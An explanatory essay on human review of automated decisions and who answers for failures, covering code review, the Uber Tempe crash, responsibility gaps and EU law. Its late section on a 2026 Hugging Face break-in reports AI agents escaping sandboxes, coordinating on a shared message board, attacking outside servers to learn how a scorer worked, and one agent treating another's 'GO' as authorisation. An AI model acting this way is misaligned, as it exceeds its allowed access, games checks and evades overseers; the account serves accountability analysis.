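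Software companies have used a final human check for decades. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to the human check there, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

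By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives roughly this picture:

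| What human reviewers did | Early 2025, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, for the same developers' organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| Did not review | 11 | about 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. This suggests that reviewers had limited time for detailed criticism and dealt with the extra work by approving it. The company's target counted accepted changes, which may have encouraged this.

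An approval without comments may still follow a careful reading, since good code often needs none. AI review tools also took over some of the checking, and their coverage rose from about 19 percent of pull requests to about 84 percent by the end. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

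The quality figures may have stayed stable because the AI tools caught what people no longer did, or because human review had not been catching many serious defects in the first place. Quality may also have fallen in ways the figures didn't measure. He and colleagues point out that undone changes and quick fixes don't capture every defect, or code that becomes harder to maintain. The study can't provide a detection rate because nobody knows how many of the changes contained faults. It does show that an organisation can keep a formal review step while people give less attention to each approval.

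### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

Perhaps the best evidence that review can work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether the county should investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Screeners see a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from county records. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw some wrong scores without knowing it.

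Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied these cases in 2020. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. The screeners had changed their decisions in response to the tool after the county introduced it, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

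This real system had an accidental input fault, the kind that the benefits caseworkers never catch. The screeners most likely did better because they had other evidence. They had heard the caller's account, which the score did not include, and they could look up the family's history. A score that was much too low might therefore have seemed odd for a family with a long record of serious reports.

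The researchers judged the displayed scores against recalculated ones, which are still only estimates of risk. A screener who rejected a wrong score could also have made a bad decision for some other reason. The study shows that screeners could partly distinguish wrong scores from right ones, but not that they caught most of the wrong ones or that children were safer as a result.

### Why some reviewers do better

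Gaube and colleagues say that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The studies fit this description well. The call screeners had a source of information outside the system, while the physicians who used CORA had mainly their own knowledge and the sources CORA had selected. The physicians caught wrong answers only when they already knew the right one.

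The students in the flight task are an exception, because they had reliable gauges and still followed wrong instructions. Independent evidence helps only if people look at it. The screeners had to listen to the caller to do their job, but the students could respond to the aid without checking the gauges. An office that only makes payslips available may therefore benefit less than one where caseworkers have to enter the income from the payslip before they see a recommendation.

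The error rate above which review starts to help differs widely between the groups:

| Reviewers | Detection rate | False override rate | Review helps if the system is wrong in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-trained physicians with planted errors (estimated) | 62% | 10% | 13% of cases |
| Dermatology physicians with CORA | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% |

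The false override rates are five to ten times the 2 percent in the benefits office. If the caseworkers performed like the physicians with CORA, their review would raise the number of errors from 500 a month to about 1,320. They would probably do better, because applying written rules to a claim is easier than answering difficult questions about skin disease. Also, many of the physicians' false overrides were ordinary mistakes they had made before seeing any advice. But the office would be unwise to assume a rate of 2 percent without measuring it.

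The general tendencies carry over between tasks better than the numbers do. People in very different jobs have followed wrong advice that they could have checked, so an organisation should expect its own reviewers to do so sometimes. A detection rate from a trial in which half the recommendations are wrong is a poor guide to the rate for a system that errs once in 50 cases, because people may search less carefully when errors are rare. Trials that use written cases also prevent doctors from examining the patient or asking another question, so reviewers could do better in practice than in the trials. Time pressure and a long queue could make them do worse.

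The office therefore needs its own figures. The false override rate is easier to measure, because every override leaves a record and someone can check all 490 in a month against payslips and bank statements. Measuring the detection rate requires planting errors, and a small test is too imprecise. If caseworkers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53 to 67 percent. These estimates apply to real errors only if the planted ones resemble those that the system and the records produce.

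## Who answers when the final review fails

An office that knows how many errors its caseworkers miss still has to decide who is accountable for those errors. The caseworker is the obvious candidate because their name is on the file. Blame similarly fell on the safety driver after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, a well-documented failure of a human check on an automated system.

### The crash in Tempe

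On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe at about 44 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to take over if the software failed. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk, and the car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

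| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
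| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle", predicts a collision and holds back the brakes | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed the object's label, it discarded its record of where the object had been. This made its prediction worse, because without that record it could not detect that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for jaywalking, although Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers and trained for them.

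Uber also deliberately limited hard braking because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for no reason. When a hazard called for very hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, the software would not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

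The Volvo had its own emergency braking system. Uber's system switched this off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

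Vasquez's job was to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Footage from inside the car shows that she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and that she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but its records show no activity at that point. According to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), an Associated Press story, her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat.

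The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had made that attentiveness less likely. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. Uber filmed its operators but seldom looked at the footage. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine. It also had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

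### Who answered for it

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents, and its rules bar it from determining liability, so its finding of probable cause is not a verdict.

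Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, reports that they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020 and that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. WSIU quotes the prosecutor telling the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash had been a matter of time.

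Uber was held accountable in Bovens's sense. A federal agency made it explain what its software did second by second, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. But the only person who faced criminal charges was the one with the least say over how the car worked.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this pattern to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and, in effect, of the people who built it.

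One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put off dealing with a filter that had been clogging for weeks.

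Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered another. The press blamed the computer. Elish thinks it mattered that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones tend to form right after a dramatic accident, when the operator is visible and nobody has examined the software. In Tempe, the police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

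Elish wrote before the prosecution, and more about public perceptions of blame than about legal liability. Her concept describes the result in Tempe well, but it fits Vasquez less easily than the operators at Three Mile Island, who lacked the information to act correctly. Vasquez had a clear view of the road, working brakes and enough time to act. The NTSB found that she had once looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and called this "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". A person who accepts a safety job and watches television on duty is at fault, even if the job is badly designed.

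Uber is still to blame for the design. The NTSB says people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable. Uber gave Vasquez that task, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and rarely checked on her. Neither party's fault reduces the other's, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

One way to tell a moral crumple zone from ordinary fault is to ask whether a careful person in the same position would have prevented the harm. In Tempe, a careful person probably would have. In the benefits office, a careful caseworker would not have caught the 150 wrong records, because the file supports the wrong answer. A manager who disciplined caseworkers for those errors would be using them as a crumple zone, but it might be fair to discipline a caseworker for approving claims without reading them.

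### Does learning software leave nobody responsible?

Some philosophers worry about the opposite outcome, in which no one can fairly take the blame. *The responsibility gap* (2004), by the programmer turned philosopher Andreas Matthias, gave the worry its name. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
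2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its manufacturer and operator cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. They therefore lack the control that responsibility requires, and nobody can justly hold them morally responsible or liable.
4. Society is not going to give up such machines.
5. Some harms will therefore have nobody responsible for them, and traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill the gap.

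The first premise matches how people treat ordinary machines. The operator answers for what a machine does if it behaves as its manual describes, but not if, for example, its brakes fail without warning. Matthias thinks this arrangement doesn't work for learning machines because no manual can describe their future behaviour.

The second premise is true of individual cases but less true of patterns. The supplier of the benefits model can't predict which 250 claims the model will get wrong next month, but it can predict that there will be about 250. In negligence law, it is usually enough that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if not the particular accident. Uber could not have predicted the exact sequence of labels its software would give Herzberg, but it could easily have predicted that someone would cross the road away from a crosswalk, since its cars had driven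 that route about 50,000 times.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar but more general claim, that using autonomous systems doesn't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. One reason to agree with the first part is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine. People can answer for taking that risk even if they couldn't foresee the outcome, much as the owner of an excitable dog answers for letting it off the lead near a playground.

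This reply is weakest where a risk was small, well tested and worth taking. Suppose the supplier and the office both did everything anyone could reasonably ask, but the model still wrongly rejected a claim and the claimant lost her home. There may be nobody to blame. Accidents without a culprit long predate AI, and societies deal with them through insurance, compensation funds and strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it wasn't at fault. These arrangements compensate the victim but don't give her someone to be angry with, and people disagree about whether that is a real loss.

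Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps. Matthias's is the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame. The other three are, roughly, a moral accountability gap, in which people may be unable to explain their own conduct; a public accountability gap, in which public bodies may be unable to explain theirs to citizens; and an active responsibility gap, in which the people who build or use a system may not recognise their duty to prevent harm. The benefits office could have a public accountability gap without a culpability gap. If the supplier keeps its model secret, the office can't explain a refusal to the claimant, but it is plainly to blame for buying a system it can't explain.

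An earlier paper by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposes to prevent gaps through "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands its abilities and effects and recognises their own moral responsibility for them.

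Uber's car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to a person in the road, though everyone involved wanted it to avoid people. The tracing condition is more complicated. Vasquez knew her duties, but the engineers and managers knew much more about why the car would hold off braking, so the condition, properly applied, leads to them as well. The two conditions are good guidance for designers. They are less help once somebody has built a system that doesn't meet them, because a victim then knows that control was missing but not who should answer for it.

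Matthias now seems to attribute much of the difficulty to power. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore rules.

### Measuring a reviewer's share of the decision

Whether a reviewer really controls a decision is partly a question of fact, and Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure it. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Let Y be the system's recommendation and Z the final decision. The human share is:

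Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. The share that remains is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the decision and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict the decision at all.

Suppose the benefits system recommends refusing half of a batch of doubtful claims and paying the other half. The final decisions are also split evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. If a caseworker changes one recommendation in 1,000, equally often in each direction, then:

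H(Z|Y) = −0.001 × log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 × log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011

The caseworker's share is therefore about 1 percent, even though every decision carries the caseworker's signature. The share rises quickly with more frequent changes:

| Recommendations the caseworker changes | Human share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 2 | 100% |

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to an imaginary weapon system in which a person makes the final decision on every target. They assumed that the person and the machine observe different signs of a target, and that the person makes the best use of both. The human share fell below 20 percent when the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. The share was much higher when the person and the machine's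 designers placed very different values on the two kinds of error, because the person then had a reason to depart from the machine's advice.

They conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". As systems improve, people may remain in the process only to satisfy a regulation, and may face unjustified legal liability for results they barely affected.

A low share doesn't prove that a caseworker isn't checking the claims. If the system is nearly always right, a caseworker who checks every claim thoroughly will agree with it nearly every time, and will get the same score as one who never opens a file. A caseworker could also reach the 100 percent in the table without doing good work, by ignoring the system and tossing a coin. One who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because the recommendation would still predict the decision perfectly.

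The measure is also an average over many decisions, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which concerns one event. Vasquez's average influence over where the car went was probably tiny, yet she could have stopped it in the few seconds that mattered. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model ignores time pressure and assumes that people and machines perform consistently. A follow-up, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), describes itself as a proof of concept. For now the measure is most useful as a warning. If an office's caseworkers have a share of 1 percent, someone should check whether the system is excellent or the review is a formality.

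### Oversight rules as a shield

Rules that require human review may do harm if the review has little effect. Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. Some of the policies forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues first that people can't do what these policies expect, for reasons like those illustrated by the experiments on doctors and recruiters.

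Green's second argument is about accountability. A rule that promises human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, because the reviewer appears to control the risk. When something goes wrong, the vendor can say that its product only gives advice, and the agency can say that a trained official made the decision. The official is left to answer for both, despite not having chosen the product, and may have had two and a half minutes to review the file.

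In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, although neither the defendant nor anyone else in the courtroom could examine how the company calculated them. The court required written warnings about the scores' limits, and it justified using the scores partly on the ground that judges were free to disregard them.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system, so the main check would come earlier.

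There is still a good case for keeping the reviewer. A claimant who has been refused money needs someone who can listen to her, look at a payslip and change the result, which a committee that approved the software two years earlier can't do. The call screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow wrong scores, which suggests that reviewers with their own information can notice faults nobody anticipated. A legal duty to review also gives courts a rule to enforce when an office only pretends to review.

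Removing the reviewer wouldn't automatically make vendors and agencies more accountable, because they might blame the software instead. Green's argument is therefore stronger as a case against treating review as sufficient than as a case for abolishing it. It implies that a reviewer's signature should never count as a defence for those who designed the reviewer's job.

### Duties by stage in the EU's AI Act

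The EU's AI Act places duties on providers and deployers before anything goes wrong. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but lawmakers postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, including decisions on public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

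| Article | Stage | Who has the duty | What it requires | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Input, when building | Provider | Relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data, as free of errors as possible, with checks for bias | Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 |
| 14 | Final review | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override outputs and stop the system | Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 |
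| 25 | Handover between companies | Anyone who rebrands a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or turns another system to a high-risk use | The provider's duties | Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 |
| 26 | Input, when running, and use | Deployer | Following the instructions, supplying suitable input data, keeping logs, and choosing reviewers with the competence, training, authority and support they need | Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 |

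The provider and the deployer can share responsibility for a stage. For final review, the provider has to make oversight possible and the deployer has to staff it. Under Article 25, a party's duties can also change when its role changes. If the benefits office set up a general-purpose language model to assess claims, the office would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties.

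None of these duties falls on the caseworker personally. An office that gave its reviewers no authority to disagree, or no time to read, would struggle to show that it had met Article 26. In that respect the Act works against moral crumple zones, although it can't stop a manager from blaming a caseworker internally.

The Act covers the benefits office's three kinds of error unevenly. Using the score for renewals against the supplier's instructions would breach Article 26. The model's 250 errors come under Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and makes the provider declare it, so a supplier that promised an error rate of 3 percent and achieved 2.5 may have complied fully. The mistyped incomes are harder to place, because Article 26 requires input data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and an income of 3,100 is relevant to a claim even if it isn't the claimant's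 actual income. To address that mistake, the claimant would have to turn to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people have mistakes corrected.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

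The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer, but courts have not always accepted weak review as enough. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to cut off drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than a symbolic act and treated the decisions as automated.

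The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score, which estimated how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank made decisions.

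The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would be outside Article 22 because it only produced a score. The bank would be covered but couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The applicant would then have rights only against the bank, which couldn't answer her. The court therefore ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

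This moves accountability from the party that acts on an output to the party that produces it. It also makes output and decision harder to separate in the three-stage model, because the bank's use of SCHUFA's output turned that output into a decision. SCHUFA's legal duties now depend on how much weight its customers give its scores, which it may have no way to observe.

The ruling would not apply to every supplier. SCHUFA calculated scores itself from data it held about people. When a company only sells software that the benefits office runs on its own records, the office would probably be responsible for both the score and the refusal. If its caseworkers followed nearly every recommendation, a claimant could argue that the refusals were automated despite the signatures. Douer and Meyer's measure might serve as evidence, as long as the court also asked whether the caseworkers agreed because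 they had checked the recommendations.

In February 2025, the same court ruled in a later case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of her credit rating. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh it against the person's rights.

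### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act leads mainly to fines and orders, so an injured person needs another route to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Claimants will sue under those national laws, so they may have to wait longer for the new rules in a country that misses the deadline.

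Under the directive, a manufacturer has to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The old rules, from 1985, left it unclear whether software counted as a product. Under the new rules, software counts as a product, including AI, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Tracing a fault is usually the claimant's hardest task, and the directive makes it easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court can also presume it, though the manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption. Such rules could change the outcome of Porter and colleagues' example of a collision at sea, where a victim might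 sue over dirty cameras because the classifier was too hard to investigate.

The directive also deals with the final reviewer, in a way that is close to the reverse of a moral crumple zone. Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour, a radiologist approves the result, and the delay harms the patient. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the radiologist should have noticed. It may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that dispute to be settled.

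The directive would not help most of the benefits claimants, however. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A claimant who went without a month's money would have to rely on an appeal, data protection law or national rules on the liability of public bodies. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI on the basis of fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

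### An airline and its chatbot

Courts can also hold a deployer to its system's output under much older law. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt applied after he flew, and Air Canada refused.

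Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives told customers, including the chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

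Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the link, which in effect made the customer the final reviewer. The tribunal asked why he should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and why he should have known which part to trust. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

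The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but it shows how little some disputes depend on tracing the cause of an error. Nobody established whether the chatbot's mistake came from an outdated document, a badly written instruction or false information generated by the model. The cause would matter to Air Canada if it wanted to repair the chatbot or recover the money from a supplier. Moffatt only had to show that the airline had given him wrong information, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that it had cost him money.

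## Agents, feedback loops and checks placed earlier

In the benefits example so far, each claim has moved in one direction, from the records to the recommendation to the caseworker. Many AI systems don't work this way. Their outputs may become inputs months later, when somebody uses past decisions to train the next model. An agent may also change something in the world before anyone reads what it did.

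### When past decisions become training data

Suppose the benefits office can inspect 100 claims a month for fraud in two districts, North and South. The districts have equal numbers of claims, and 10 percent of the claims in each are fraudulent. In the first month, managers happen to send 60 inspectors' visits to North and 40 to South. After that, software sends 80 to whichever district has more recorded fraud so far. On average, this happens:

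| Month | Inspections in North and South | Fraud found that month | North's share of all fraud found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 and 40 | 6 and 4 | 60% |
| 2 | 80 and 20 | 8 and 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 80 and 20 | 8 and 2 | 73% |
| 12 | 80 and 20 | 8 and 2 | 78% |

After a year, the records contain 94 frauds in North and 26 in South, although the districts are identical. A model trained on these records would probably learn to treat an address in North as a sign of fraud. Even if South had the higher fraud rate, at 12 percent of claims, inspectors would still find more fraud in North in the first month, and the software would keep sending them there.

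Every entry in these records is correct, so checking them one at a time won't reveal the fault. An investigator could blame the skewed data, the rule that ranks districts by total fraud, or how managers used the ranking. Each month's data also depends on the month before, back to a first allocation that may have been an accident. It makes more sense to ask who decided to rank districts by totals and feed the results back in.

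The office could correct the ranking by dividing the fraud found by the number of inspections, which gives 10 percent in both districts, but only if it has counted the inspections that found nothing. In 2018 Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved that predictive policing software can create a similar loop, and showed that filtering its input can prevent it. The office could also test whether its targeting works by reserving some inspections for claims chosen at random, though these would find less fraud if it does.

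Human review can also contribute to a feedback loop. Suppose the supplier retrains the benefits model on the office's final decisions. Each month the caseworkers miss about 50 errors from the model or from misapplied scores, and change 190 correct recommendations to wrong ones. All of these roughly 240 wrong decisions would enter the training data labelled as correct.

### The Hugging Face break-in

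In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability.

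According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around this isolation through a software service they all shared. They used it to leave messages for each other and reach the internet, then got into Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. They apparently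 attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

A person could hardly have reviewed these actions one by one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. A reviewer who spent two and a half minutes on each action, as the benefits caseworkers do on each claim, would need more than 730 hours to read them all.

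People did see warning signs, however. OpenAI's technical report describes several:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
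| 5 July | Responders found that someone or something had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping evaluations and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

By 19 July, the break-in had been over for six days and Hugging Face had already announced it.

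### Which stage was at fault?

The evidence for blaming the input is the tasks themselves. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible to solve in the intended way, but an impossible task does no harm if the agent stops and reports it.

The case for blaming processing rests partly on training. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The surrounding software also mattered. In preliminary tests after the incident, using the standard instructions and software from OpenAI's products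 made attempts to break into infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer.

The output is the hardest stage to blame, because the test required only an answer. A reviewer who checked the answers would have seen nothing about Hugging Face. All the harm came from actions between the task and the answer, which would count as internal details of processing in the three-stage model.

The model is also hard to apply to the way the agents influenced each other. In OpenAI's account, one agent noted in its reasoning that its task did not cover Hugging Face's real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first treated this as authorisation and continued. Its log would contain an approval that no person had given. Each agent's output could become an input for hundreds of others, so examining one agent's input, process and output would leave much of what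 happened unexplained.

Under Porter and colleagues' test, the impossible tasks, the training rewards, the weak isolation and the advice on 27 June may all have been causes. Weaknesses in other companies' software were also causes. But OpenAI controlled the tasks, the training, the sandboxes and the decision to continue, so it is much easier to say who should explain the incident than which stage failed.

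OpenAI explained it to outside investigators in unusual detail, but also limited what they could investigate. METR says OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and that the investigation did not cover the causes in training, the safeguards or OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes any redaction of important information. In Bovens's terms, the investigators could ask some of the questions but could not impose consequences.

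### Setting rules before the agent acts

If nobody can review an agent's actions one at a time, people can do more of the oversight before the agent starts and after it finishes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea from the concept of meaningful human control. The principal, who delegates a task to the agent, writes down the rules and values it should follow and when it must hand control back. Afterwards, the principal inspects what the agent did and revises the rules.

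Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring system with an agent that collects missing documents and pays claims. The rules have four kinds of content:

| Content | Example for the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Pay people who qualify, as quickly as possible |
| Limits on authority | Ask claimants for documents, but never contact their employers |
| Considerations for unclear cases | A missed rent payment is worse than a late query |
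| Conditions for calling a person | The recorded income has more than doubled since last year |

The last rule could catch the mistyped 3,100, but it wouldn't help a new claimant, who has no earlier record.

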